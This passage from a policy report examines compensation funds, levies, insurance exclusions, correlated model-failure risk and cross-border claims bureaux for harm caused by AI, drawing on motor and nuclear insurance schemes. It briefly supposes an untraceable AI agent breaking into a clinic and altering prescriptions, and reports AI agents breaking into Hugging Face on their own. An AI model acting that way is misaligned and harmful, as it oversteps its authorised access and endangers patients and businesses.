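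### Two proposals for an AI fund

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose guarantee schemes for AI modelled on those that protect bank depositors, investors and insurance customers. They are mainly concerned with harm that nobody could have foreseen. Courts generally limit liability to foreseeable harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue that this limit applies even to strict liability, because strict liability assumes that somebody could recognise and control the danger.

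Machine learning systems can fail in unexpected ways. Erdélyi and Erdélyi cite an experiment in which researchers trained a system on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. The system used the snow to tell them apart, so it labelled huskies in snow as wolves.

Their schemes would pay when an unforeseeable failure left nobody liable, or when a lawsuit would be too complicated or expensive. Ideally, only substantial losses would qualify, and victims who accepted payment would give up their right to sue. Each sector, such as health or transport, would have its own scheme, and AI companies would pay into it in advance according to their risk. Membership would be compulsory, because otherwise the least reliable firms would be the most eager to join.

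Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a fund with a much larger task than a motor guarantee fund. The Swiss motor fund pays when a driver is liable but no insurer can pay, whereas theirs would also pay when nobody is liable. This would help people whom the law now leaves with nothing. But it would make the fund's costs very hard to predict, and a company could save money by arguing that nobody could have foreseen its mistake, since other companies would then share the bill. The EU's new product liability rules should also let many injured people claim compensation without proving fault. An AI fund would do better to start with harm for which somebody is liable and leave gaps in liability to lawmakers.

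Erdélyi and Erdélyi also thought that an AI crisis was unlikely to exhaust the schemes, and that they would probably never need to collect extra money after a disaster. This now looks too optimistic. Thousands of businesses can depend on the same model, and the Romanian fund lost 2.55 billion lei in 2023 on ordinary motor insurance. Their case for collecting money in advance is stronger, because a fund that charges members only after a failure takes money from the surviving companies when they may be struggling themselves.

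A separate proposal for a European compensation fund followed in 2024. The fund would cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm caused by systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Victims would not have to prove a defect. Providers would finance the fund, and distributors would pay instead when a provider was outside the EU. One assessor would decide simple claims, and at least three would decide complicated ones. Ordinary liability law would still cover property damage and financial loss.

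The patient in Lyon might get his money sooner from this fund than from an insurer. But the fund would pay even when the deployer was adequately insured, so it would largely replace liability insurance for injuries and would need enough money to cover them all. Victims of untraceable agents would also struggle to show that a high-risk system had harmed them, since they couldn't find out which system it was.

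### Untraceable agents and false claims

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a small clinic's computers, alters its prescription records and disappears. Investigators trace the agent to a rented server but never discover who was running it. One patient takes the wrong dose and spends a month in hospital, and restoring the files costs the clinic €40,000.

Under the motor rules, the fund would compensate the patient. Having paid for a serious injury, it couldn't refuse the clinic's claim for the files just because nobody had identified the deployer, though it could deduct up to €500. If a nurse had noticed the altered records in time to prevent the injury, the fund could refuse to pay for the files.

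That rule works for cars because the worst harm from hit-and-run accidents is physical. Untraceable agents seem more likely to steal money or damage data, so the same rule would leave most of their victims without compensation. But claims for these losses are the easiest to invent. A business could blame an unknown agent for files it lost through its own carelessness, or even run an agent against itself. The fund could require independent evidence, such as records from a bank or cloud host, or signs that the same agent had attacked other victims. It could also make businesses bear a fixed percentage of each loss, since €500 would hardly deter a false claim for €40,000.

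Even an honest victim may struggle to prove that AI was involved. Skid marks and broken glass show that a vehicle was involved in a crash, but an AI agent that breaks into a computer may leave similar traces to a human hacker. If the fund paid only for attacks by AI, it could compensate one clinic and refuse another with identical losses because of a detail that neither could check.

Many untraceable agents will belong to criminals, and AI companies could reasonably object to paying for every fraud in which somebody used a chatbot. Some countries already compensate crime victims from public money, as the Netherlands does through a fund for victims of violent crime that gets its budget from the justice ministry. But if nobody knows who ran an agent, nobody can tell whether that person intended the harm, so the AI fund can't exclude deliberate harm in those cases.

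The fund would therefore have to limit cover by type of loss. It could start with physical injuries, including those from deliberate attacks, and any accompanying property damage. Once it knew how many false claims to expect, it could add financial losses without an injury, first for individuals and small businesses. This would leave out some people with real losses, including patients whose records an unknown agent had leaked.

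### What a levy would cost

Nobody knows how much an AI fund would have to pay, but a hypothetical example shows the scale of the levy. Suppose the fund expects to pay €60 million a year, and AI companies earn €30 billion a year in the countries that belong to the scheme:

€60 million ÷ €30 billion = 0.002, or 0.2 percent of revenue.

A company with €5 million in revenue would pay €10,000 a year, and one with €1 billion would pay €2 million. If claims doubled, the levy would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 percent of revenue.

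This leaves nothing for a reserve. Claims from the 300 misread scans would use up a year's budget if the deployer's insurer had failed. In 2025 the Swiss fund's insolvency reserve grew by CHF 2.90 for every franc it paid to victims. An AI fund that saved in the same proportion would need another €174 million a year, which would raise the levy to almost 0.8 percent. Investment returns would eventually cover part of this, as they do in Switzerland. No affordable reserve would be enough for the largest disasters without state backing.

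Charging every company the same rate would be simple, but it would make a firm that writes advertisements pay as much as one that recommends doses. Switzerland charges by type of vehicle. In 2026, because the pattern of claims had changed, it cut the rate for motorcycles from half the car rate to a third, and raised the rate for heavy vehicles from double to triple. An AI fund could apply the same multiples to different uses:

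| Type of use | Revenue | Rate | Yearly levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause serious injury if it fails, such as medical advice | €3 billion | 0.6% | €18 million |
| Ordinary business use | €18 billion | 0.2% | €36 million |
| Unlikely to hurt anyone, such as writing advertisements | €9 billion | 0.067% | €6 million |
| Total | €30 billion | 0.2% on average | €60 million |

General-purpose models would be hard to classify, because their providers often don't know what customers use them for. The fund could charge such a provider the ordinary rate and collect the extra amount for medical use from the deployer, who has to declare the use anyway.

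### Who should pay the levy

Motor funds collect their levy along with insurance premiums, but an AI fund couldn't rely on that alone because companies with no duty to insure would also have to pay.

Providers are a better starting point for the levy because there are few large ones, they keep accounts, and they would pass some of the cost on to deployers. The levy should charge the same revenue only once. Otherwise the fund would charge the American provider on the €30,000 it earns from the Irish company, then charge the Irish company on the same €30,000 when it bills the hospital. Letting companies deduct what they had paid for models, as they do under value added tax, would solve this.

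A revenue levy would collect little from open-weight models, which many developers give away. Someone running a copied model on a rented server still pays for the server, so the fund could also charge cloud hosts a small percentage of what they earn from renting out the specialised chips that run AI. This would reach some anonymous operators without requiring hosts to inspect their work. It would miss people who run models on their own machines and would also charge scientists who rent the same chips for weather forecasting.

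Erdélyi and Erdélyi would generally take no money from taxpayers or AI users, because they want the levy to influence how AI companies behave. Companies will pass some of the levy on to users, but having to pay it first still gives them a reason to reduce the risk. AI insurers should bear the cost when one of them becomes insolvent, since an AI company can't stop an insurer from selling policies too cheaply. At first there might be too few AI insurers to build a reserve, so the levy on AI companies would have to help fund it for some years.

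### Whether careful firms would subsidise careless ones

Careful AI companies would help pay for harm caused by others, as careful motorists already do. A Swiss driver who has always been insured pays CHF 3.90 a year to the compensation fund, mostly to cover other people's accidents and insurers' possible failures. Few drivers are likely to mind such a small sum, but an AI company that had to pay €2 million a year would have more reason to complain, especially if its own systems were easy to trace and fully insured.

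Some of the subsidy is avoidable. The fund can recover money from uninsured deployers who have any, and it could keep the fines from deployers who broke a duty to insure. It could also give a discount to providers whose agents carried a digital signature identifying the deployer, because harm from those agents would rarely be untraceable. Providers that let anonymous customers run agents would pay the full rate.

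Erdélyi and Erdélyi recommend a separate fund for each sector, which would keep advertising firms from paying for medical mistakes. They acknowledge that smaller funds are less stable, and Liechtenstein's reserve, for example, is only CHF 1.6 million. A single fund with different rates for different uses would have more money available for a disaster and still charge riskier companies more.

None of this would remove the subsidy for untraceable agents. The fund can't charge the firm responsible if nobody can identify it, and even basing its rates on past claims would mean guessing which providers' models had caused the harm. The Swiss fund has the same problem with most of its cases, and shares the cost among all motorists so that the victims don't have to bear it.

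## Pricing the risk and keeping insured firms careful

A guarantee fund can charge companies more for medical chatbots than for advertising tools, but it has no good way to tell a careful chatbot company from a careless one. An insurer can ask questions before it sells a policy, inspect the company and charge according to what it finds. The insurer also has to predict its total losses well enough to stay solvent, which is much harder for AI than for cars.

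### Why motor losses average out

Cars resemble one another, accidents are common, and insurers have decades of records showing what accidents cost. Most accidents are also unrelated. When the driver from Poznań hits the cyclist in Berlin, other Polish drivers are no more likely to crash that day. Icy roads and motorway pile-ups are exceptions, but they rarely affect more than a small share of an insurer's customers.

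Suppose an insurer sells n policies. Let σ be the standard deviation of a year's loss on one policy, which measures how far that loss typically strays from its average. Let ρ be the correlation between the losses on any two policies, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The standard deviation of the average loss per policy is then

σ√((1−ρ)/n + ρ)

The first term under the root shrinks as the insurer sells more policies, but the second stays the same however many it sells.

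For example, suppose an insurer writes 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a €20,000 claim in a year. The expected loss per policy is €200, and the standard deviation (σ) is about €1,990.

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the average loss | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01σ | About €20 per policy |
| 0.05 | About 0.22σ | About €445 per policy |

If losses were unrelated, a premium of €250 would cover the claims in nearly every year. With a correlation of just 0.05, the typical deviation is more than twice the expected loss, so the same premium could fall far short. Selling a million policies would barely help, because the standard deviation of the average loss would still be about 0.22σ. At that correlation, even an infinitely large insurer's results would be no steadier than those of an insurer with 20 unrelated policies.

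### One faulty model, thousands of policies

Many AI deployers use the same model, so their losses can be correlated. Pooling many policies does not average out losses that tend to happen together.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers and charges each €3,000 a year, or €30 million in total. In an ordinary year, 1 percent of them cause a claim, averaging €200,000, so the insurer pays out €20 million. But 4,000 of the deployers use the same model, and about once in 20 years a faulty update causes a tenth of those 4,000 to harm somebody. That year brings 400 extra claims, worth €80 million, so the insurer owes €100 million in claims after collecting €30 million in premiums.

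The correlation between any two of those 4,000 deployers is only about 0.03, so the insurer could easily miss it until the bad year came. After ten years of ordinary results, the business would look healthy.

Charging for the extra claims is easier than covering the cost of the capital behind them. The claims average €4 million a year over 20 years, or €400 per policy. The insurer also needs access to €80 million in every one of those years, because it doesn't know when the faulty update will come. If investors want an extra 10 percent a year for committing that money, the insurer has to pay them €8 million a year, twice the expected claims.

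Insurers limit their hurricane losses by capping how many houses they cover on one coast and passing some of the risk to reinsurers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder for AI. Unlike a hurricane, which has a name, a date and a measurable strength, a model failure has no obvious trigger and no scale of severity. Spreading policies across countries doesn't help much, because the same model may be running in several of them.

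An insurer could limit how many of its customers use any one model, or give a discount to deployers that can switch to another provider's model. But because there are only a handful of large providers, it would still have thousands of customers relying on each.

### Insurers' AI exclusions

Most business liability policies don't mention AI, and companies have generally assumed the policies cover it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes how American insurers are preparing to remove that cover. More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions with state regulators. Most use three standard templates that became available in January 2026, and regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the filings. The company that writes the templates confirmed in July that it was working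 on new ones for AI agents.

Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. But some exclusions are extremely broad. WR Berkley's applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because the other side's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint. A compulsory policy could not exclude claims this broadly, just as a motor policy cannot refuse to pay a victim because the driver was drunk.

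Insurers can also reduce cover without adding a new exclusion. The law firm Fenwick warns that they are narrowing definitions and revising their basic policy forms, sometimes leaving gaps that no single policy fills.

Many AI losses fall under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude them, which the industry calls silent cover. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports an estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in such policies. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells dedicated cover for agents and so benefits if companies distrust their existing policies, though its co-authors included people from other insurers, brokers and universities.

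The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why silent cover is unreliable. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* explains that most cyber policies are written for attacks by a human intruder or by malicious code that a human deployed. An agent acting on its own may meet neither description. This gap concerns Hugging Face's insurance for its own losses, but a patient claiming against a clinic's liability insurer could face a similar argument over the policy's wording.

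Excluding a risk from ordinary policies need not harm victims if separate policies cover it. General business policies commonly exclude cars, for example, but motor policies cover them. AI exclusions are a problem because insurers are adding them before enough separate policies exist. Cyber insurance went through the same sequence, and CSIS estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature.

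### Specialist AI policies

A small market for dedicated AI cover has appeared. CSIS and Leung and colleagues describe more than a dozen products, including these:

| Policy | What it covers | Main limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure, since 2018 | An AI system performing below an agreed standard | Pays under a guarantee to the system's customers |
| AXA XL's AI extension, since October 2024 | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | Only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
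| Armilla's liability policy, since April 2025 | False output, poor performance, regulatory breaches | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC's agent policy, since July 2025 | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million, with certification and quarterly tests |

The 300 misread scans in Lyon would cost €60 million, more than either of the last two policies could pay. Munich Re's guarantee might compensate the hospital that bought the software, but it isn't designed to pay the patient. AXA XL's extension would not cover a clinic that used somebody else's chatbot.

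The largest AI companies can't buy enough cover either. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. Anthropic is paying a single $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

Leung and colleagues provide the most systematic picture of the market. In May 2026, they compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from insurers' public information. Insurers addressed only 461 of them, offering cover in 53 percent of those, leaving it unclear in 28 percent and excluding it in 20 percent.

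The 53 percent is less encouraging than it sounds because 14 of the 26 products were specialist AI policies, which few businesses have. A 2025 table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, shows much less cover because it deals with the main kinds of corporate insurance. CSIS counts 112 combinations of risk and policy in the table, of which 90 are excluded. Leung and colleagues also relied on insurers' public descriptions rather than contract wording, and call their cover figures an upper bound.

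They found that insurers have avoided the most dangerous risk, a failure in one model that brings claims from many policyholders at once. None of the 26 products protects insurers against such a failure.

The available cover doesn't match recorded harm very well. A companion study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a system gradually becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the researchers found no incidents of it. Only three covered fraud using faked voices or video, the most frequent recent threat. The mismatch doesn't prove that insurers chose badly, because drift may do harm that nobody notices. Drift is also easy to test against an agreed standard, which may explain why insurers are willing to cover it.

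A scheme that starts with physical injury is better placed. In the Geneva Association's table, injury and property damage from defective AI are among the few risks that ordinary liability policies still cover. The new exclusions could change that, because some of them apply to these policies.

### Whether AI is uninsurable

The Geneva Association also tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk. Generative AI failed three outright and raised concerns on five more. CSIS considers information asymmetry the most serious failure, meaning that a company knows far more than its insurer about which models it uses and how it checks them. Generative AI also clearly fails the criterion on the largest possible loss. CSIS is inconsistent about the third failure, naming loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

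To show how unpredictable losses are, CSIS lists a chatbot's mistake that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, a $25 million fraud using a faked video of executives, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These are four different kinds of case, so the range is less worrying if the law requires insurance for one kind of AI use at a time.

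Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American scholars of insurance law, think fears about insurability are exaggerated, according to CSIS. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will grow, as it did for cyberattacks. They may be right about ordinary claims. Their argument is weaker when a model that many firms use fails, because insurers in a growing market would sell more policies that depend on the same few models.

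### What CSIS recommends

The first of CSIS's four recommendations to American policymakers is a national database of AI incidents, modelled on one in which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses. Companies could report ordinary incidents confidentially, with some protection from penalties. The law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

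This would show insurers which failures happen, but Leung and colleagues point out that incident records don't show how often insurers receive claims or how much they pay. An AI bureau could help fill this gap by recording the cause, country and final cost of every claim it settled. It would handle only cross-border claims, so its members would have to add data on their domestic ones.

The second recommendation is to form a working group of state and federal officials to decide how broad AI exclusions should be. It would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each kind of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar rule for cyberattacks in 2019. Insurers would probably respond to the AI rule by adding more exclusions at first, but companies would at least know what coverage they needed to buy.

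CSIS also wants governments to license independent organisations that check AI systems for insurers and others. Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five such organisations from July 2027. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for CSIS's report.

The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that AI developers would choose and pay their own checkers, just as banks shopped around for generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the checkers would need a public licence, that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check, and that insurers would still have their own money at stake. These safeguards help, but a licensed checker still wants to be hired again. It would be safer for the insurer or the bureau to choose the checker and bill the developer.

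CSIS's fourth recommendation, which addresses the largest losses, is that Congress prepare federal support for AI disasters, modeled on a law for nuclear power.

### Layered cover for a disaster

American power companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because insurers would not cover them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and backed that insurance with government money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how insurers then pooled their resources in American Nuclear Insurers.

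The system now has three layers. An operator's own insurance pays first. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the country's reactor operators share the next part of the bill, which they pay only after the accident. The federal government is the third layer.

AIUC and its co-authors have sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool were $20 billion, the layers would divide losses like this:

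| Who pays | $300 million loss | $8 billion loss | $30 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $300 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| AI companies together | Nothing | $7.5 billion | $20 billion |
| The state | Nothing | Nothing | $9.5 billion |

If ten large AI companies shared the middle layer equally, the $8 billion loss would cost each of them $750 million, so each would have a reason to care how safely the others worked. This incentive would weaken if the state paid first or charged too little for its promise to pay, because it would then be subsidising the companies that created the risk.

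The history of the American nuclear industry suggests that billing companies after an accident isn't enough to make them watch one another. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but according to Trout, operators created their own safety institute and a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. An AI scheme should collect at least part of the middle layer in advance, as Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose for their funds.

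Nuclear power is easier to insure in this way because there are about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator. CSIS notes that a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies that share no regulator. Someone would have to decide whether 5,000 claims came from one failure, which would reach the upper layers, or from many small ones, which would not.

That decision could be worth billions. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war covered a $1.4 billion loss, before settling in January 2024. An AI law could avoid some disputes of this kind by treating all harm from the same defect in the same model as one event. The experts the bureaux appoint to examine faulty updates could decide which claims belong to that event.

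The layers would also have to pay for harm abroad. If an American model injured patients in Lyon and the American layers covered only losses in the United States, the French bureau would have a guarantee backed by very little money.

### How insurance can make firms careless

Forcing companies to insure raises an obvious worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage.

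The company discussed earlier has €200,000 in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing €2 million of harm. Suppose having a doctor review its riskiest answers would halve that chance and cost €4,000 a year. The review would prevent €10,000 of expected harm a year, so it is clearly worth doing. Whether the company does it depends on how much of that €10,000 the company itself would save.

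| Company | Insurance | Yearly saving from the review | Worth €4,000 to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | €1,000 | No |
| Small | Same premium for everyone | Nothing | No |
| Small | Same premium, with a €100,000 deductible | €500 | No |
| Small | Premium falls with the risk | €10,000 | Yes |
| Large, able to pay €2 million | None | €10,000 | Yes |
| Large, able to pay €2 million | Same premium for everyone | Nothing | No |

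Compulsory insurance at a flat price therefore makes the large company less careful but does little harm to the behaviour of the small company, which was already careless. If premiums reflect the risk, the small company becomes as careful as a large one that pays for its own mistakes.

A deductible, or excess, gives the company some reason to be careful, but it can't usefully be larger than what the company can pay. In a compulsory scheme the insurer should pay the victim in full and collect the deductible afterwards, as European motor insurers must.

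Motor insurers also raise premiums after claims, but this works poorly for rare, serious harm. A company with a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and a company with half that risk has about a 95 percent chance. After a decade, the two would most likely have identical records. Some claims also arrive years after the mistake, when the company may have changed its system or closed.

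AI insurers would therefore have to rely more on audits. AIUC has taken this approach since its launch, with a plan to combine insurance, audits and a safety standard for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). An insurer that checks whether a doctor reviews the riskiest answers can lower the premium long before any claims record shows that the review works. But an audit that costs €10,000 would cancel out the whole benefit of the review. Small deployers would need cheap, standard checks for each type of use.

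### What happened when American states required motor insurance

The best-known evidence that compulsory insurance makes people careless concerns drivers. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made motor insurance compulsory.

The study looked at the changes in uninsured driving that followed the new laws. Simply comparing uninsured driving with deaths would not have worked, because each might affect the other. Dangerous roads, for example, might persuade more people to buy insurance. The study allowed for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and other factors such as income and unemployment. This part of the study left out states with "no-fault" laws, which in America limit drivers' right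 to sue one another.

Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 percent. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each one-point drop in that share increased traffic deaths by about 2 percent, or 26 deaths a year in an average state. They attribute the increase to people who bought insurance because of the law and then drove less carefully or drove more.

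The result is less certain than it sounds. When Cohen and Dehejia estimated directly how the laws affected deaths, their main estimate showed a small fall that could have been due to chance, and other versions showed a rise. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful to avoid getting caught, which would hide some of the effect. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that the laws affected deaths almost entirely by getting more people to insure. It still showed an effect in the same direction when they used only the years close to each law's introduction, but the effect was no longer statistically significant.

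Other research is mixed. Cohen and Dehejia mention an earlier study by Derrig and colleagues that found compulsory insurance had no significant effect on death rates. Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6 percent, but Trout cites a later review by the research organisation RAND that found no conclusive evidence of more accidents under such laws. Trout also cites a study in which American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. These drivers had volunteered, so monitoring might have less effect on people who didn't want it.

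These studies can't show how much AI companies would change their behaviour. But insurance seems to have affected how some people drive, even though careless drivers risk their own lives. A company whose chatbot recommends the wrong dose faces no physical risk, so it may respond more strongly than drivers do to who pays for the harm. The company is also easier to inspect than millions of motorists.

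Evidence from polluting companies is closer to the AI case. Trout finds that insurance appears to reduce rare, serious pollution such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. It has little effect on frequent, minor pollution, or makes it worse. Insurers are more attentive when one accident could cost them a very large sum.

### When insurers could make AI companies safer

Trout uses this difference to work out when insurers would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) well. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from compulsory cover, but other organisations funded the research.

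Insurance can improve safety only if companies take too little care without it. Trout thinks frontier AI companies do, for several reasons. Even the largest might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. They are racing for customers, many of their founders are overconfident, and a disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them. Customers put some pressure on companies to fix ordinary faults, but the strangers a catastrophe would harm have no commercial relationship with the companies.

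The insurer must then prevent enough accidents to outweigh the moral hazard it creates. Trout expects most from specialists and mutual insurers, because they know their industry and a mutual's policyholders share in the savings from fewer accidents. Insurers also give large policies more attention than small ones. An insurer can afford to send engineers to one company it covers for $2 billion, but it won't send them to 10,000 small clinics.

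Trout compares two possible laws:

| | The law Trout expects to fail | The law Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, mostly minor | Named catastrophic risks |
| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Widely allowed | Not allowed for the named risks |
| Who may insure | Almost anyone, including a company's own subsidiary | Only financially strong outside insurers |

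The preferred law would be expensive. Trout's contacts in insurance expected premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover. At that rate, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million at the usual rates for cyber insurance.

Trout expects that nobody would offer cover above about $500 million without government pressure. Trout would have the government encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers offer joint cover if the developers didn't form one.

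Requiring deployers to insure is compatible with requiring developers to insure, because the two duties would serve different purposes. A policy for a ten-person deployer looks much more like the law Trout expects to fail, but it makes sure that a patient gets paid after an ordinary mistake. A large policy for the developer would pay when the same model failed everywhere, and could serve as the first layer of disaster cover. It would also bring in an insurer with a strong reason to inspect the model itself, which small deployers' insurers can't do.

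Trout also opposes letting rich companies cover themselves with their own reserves or an insurance subsidiary, which Faure and Li would allow. Such a company can pay, but it gets no outside opinion on its risks. Faure and Li's approach still seems good enough for ordinary harm, but Trout's argument is stronger for a catastrophe whose damages could exceed everything the company owns.

There is some evidence that insurers can judge rare disasters. In 1981, researchers worked out from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government estimate was once in 20,000 years. Trout reports that a 1992 study of the accident record found the insurers' estimate more accurate. Insurers do much worse with risks they haven't thought of. They failed to foresee terrorism on the scale of 11 September 2001, and many were surprised by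 what lockdowns cost them in 2020.

### Objections to relying on insurers

The history of cyber insurance is the main reason to doubt that insurers will keep insured firms careful. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose research CSIS summarises, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on security. Insurers rarely checked closely whether customers met their requirements, and they routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

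CSIS blames the lack of independent checks and shared data, and thinks AI policy can provide both from the start. Competition would still be a problem, because an insurer that spends money on making its customers safer may lose them to a cheaper rival at renewal, and one that demands too much of them may not win them at all. In Romania, City Insurance and Euroins competed heavily on price before the supervisor stopped them.

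A bureau's members would have some protection against this. Because they would jointly guarantee one another's claims abroad, careful insurers would have a reason to demand that all members perform the same basic audits. The Romanian motor insurers had that reason too and it didn't save them, so the bureau would need the power to inspect its members' AI policies and exclude members that skipped the audits.

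Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid liability without preventing any harm. Trout reports that cyber insurers' lawyers have kept damaging findings from the courts, and that insurers covering employment claims often coach companies on avoiding lawsuits. An AI insurer might likewise advise a hospital to keep fewer logs. Trout thinks strict liability reduces this problem because it leaves lawyers less to argue about. The presumption against a deployer that fails to produce its logs would help for the same reason.

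Even a diligent insurer may not know enough to price the risk, because developers hold most of the expertise and some restrict access to their most capable models. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Trout accepts that premiums may at first reflect only rough facts, such as a company's size and the fields in which customers use its models. Such premiums would discourage companies from deploying a dangerous system too widely, but they would not reward the safer of two similar companies. The insurer could still require particular precautions, as cyber insurers now require a second proof of identity at login.

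Insurers are also private companies with no duty to weigh the public interest. They could withdraw from a useful service because it is hard to price, or tolerate harm that rarely leads to claims. Trout worries that governments might rely on insurers instead of building their own expertise. In nuclear power, insurers inspected plants and a federal regulator could revoke a plant's licence. Even with both in place, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down while American Nuclear Insurers covered the plant's operators.

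## Getting countries to join and dealing with members that do not pay

The French bureau can pay the patient in Lyon from its own funds, but it gets the €200,000 back only if Ireland has a bureau and that bureau reimburses it. Motor insurers have built such bureaux in about fifty countries without a treaty on liability, using private contracts, slow admission of new members and the threat of exclusion.

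### Joining by contract

The United Nations recommendation behind the Green Card places few demands on governments. Under a later version, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Annex 2 of the Consolidated Resolution on the Facilitation of Road Transport* (2000), each government recognises one national bureau, which every authorised motor insurer must join and help finance. The government also accepts foreign Green Cards as proof of insurance and promises in writing not to stop money from leaving the country to pay claims.

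Under the Council of Bureaux's Internal Regulations, any two bureaux can sign a standard agreement that lets each settle claims for the other. The rules on claims and repayment are mandatory, but they can choose whether to rely on cards or number plates. The agreement has no end date, and either bureau can leave with 12 months' notice.

Separate agreements between pairs of bureaux become cumbersome as membership grows. The Council had 44 member bureaux in 2006, and covering every pair would have taken 946 agreements (44 × 43 ÷ 2). Thirty of the bureaux had signed a multilateral agreement based on number plates, where they would otherwise have needed 435 separate ones.

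The multilateral agreement, in which the bureaux promise to pay claims, has long included countries outside the EU. When the bureaux renewed it in 2002, nine of the signatories were from non-EU countries, including Switzerland and Hungary. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 July 2003* (2003) then required member states to stop checking insurance on vehicles from those countries. According to NBI & NGF, the Swiss bureau and guarantee fund, Bosnia and Herzegovina joined in October 2020 and Montenegro in August 2021, again after a Commission decision.

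Two countries could start an AI scheme in the same way, provided that each recognised a bureau and made its deployers insure.

### What a new member has to prove

A government that wants to join must tell the UN commission that its bureau can handle claims against visiting drivers and has the means to meet its obligations. Admission can take many years. Russia's motor insurers began talks with the Council of Bureaux in 2002, according to UNECE's *Report of the President of the Council of Bureaux* (2006). Interfax (2023) reports that they applied in 2006, that the Russian government had to provide guarantees, and that they became transitional members in January 2009. They became full members in July 2015, three and a half years ahead of schedule.

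Uninsured driving was the main obstacle for Bulgaria and Romania, which were about to join the EU. Under the plate method, a country's insured motorists usually pay for its uninsured ones. Reviewers backed by the Council and the European Commission visited both countries in 2006 to see whether fewer than 10 percent of vehicles were uninsured. The Council believed that an insurance market could not support a higher share once vehicles crossed borders unchecked. If the two countries missed the target, their drivers would probably face insurance checks at the border even after joining the EU.

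The uninsured share of vehicles matters because insured vehicles have to cover the claims that uninsured vehicles cause. If that share is u, and insured and uninsured vehicles cause the same claims on average, each insured vehicle has to cover u/(1 − u) times the average cost of claims per vehicle on top of its own.

| Uninsured share | Extra cost per insured vehicle, if claims average €100 per vehicle |
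|---|---|
| 5% | About €5 |
| 10% | About €11 |
| 50% | €100 |
| 80% | €400 |

The Council knew of European countries outside the EU where up to 80 percent of drivers were uninsured. It also found the figures unreliable. One country's estimates ranged from 3 to 23 percent, depending on the method.

If the law required insurance for only a narrow set of AI uses, most deployers would have no policy, and a bureau that guaranteed every deployer in its country would fail this test badly. The bureau should therefore guarantee only the uses that must be insured. Before admitting a new member, reviewers from other bureaux could compare the register of those deployments with insurers' records, which would give a better estimate of how many are uninsured than the Council had for cars.

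A country with few uninsured drivers can still have insurers that become insolvent, as the Romanian collapses later showed. The Council's president acknowledged in 2006 that the system was "only as strong as its weakest link". By then the card was more than fifty years old, and the Council was still looking for a way to measure its members' financial strength. UNECE (2007) described a continuing effort to ensure that all bureaux could meet large or catastrophic claims. Motor insurers could leave this problem unsolved for so long because their claims mostly arrive one at a time. An AI bureau could receive hundreds of claims in its first month, so it should have to show what cash and reinsurance it has before it joins.

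### Bulgaria's unpaid bills

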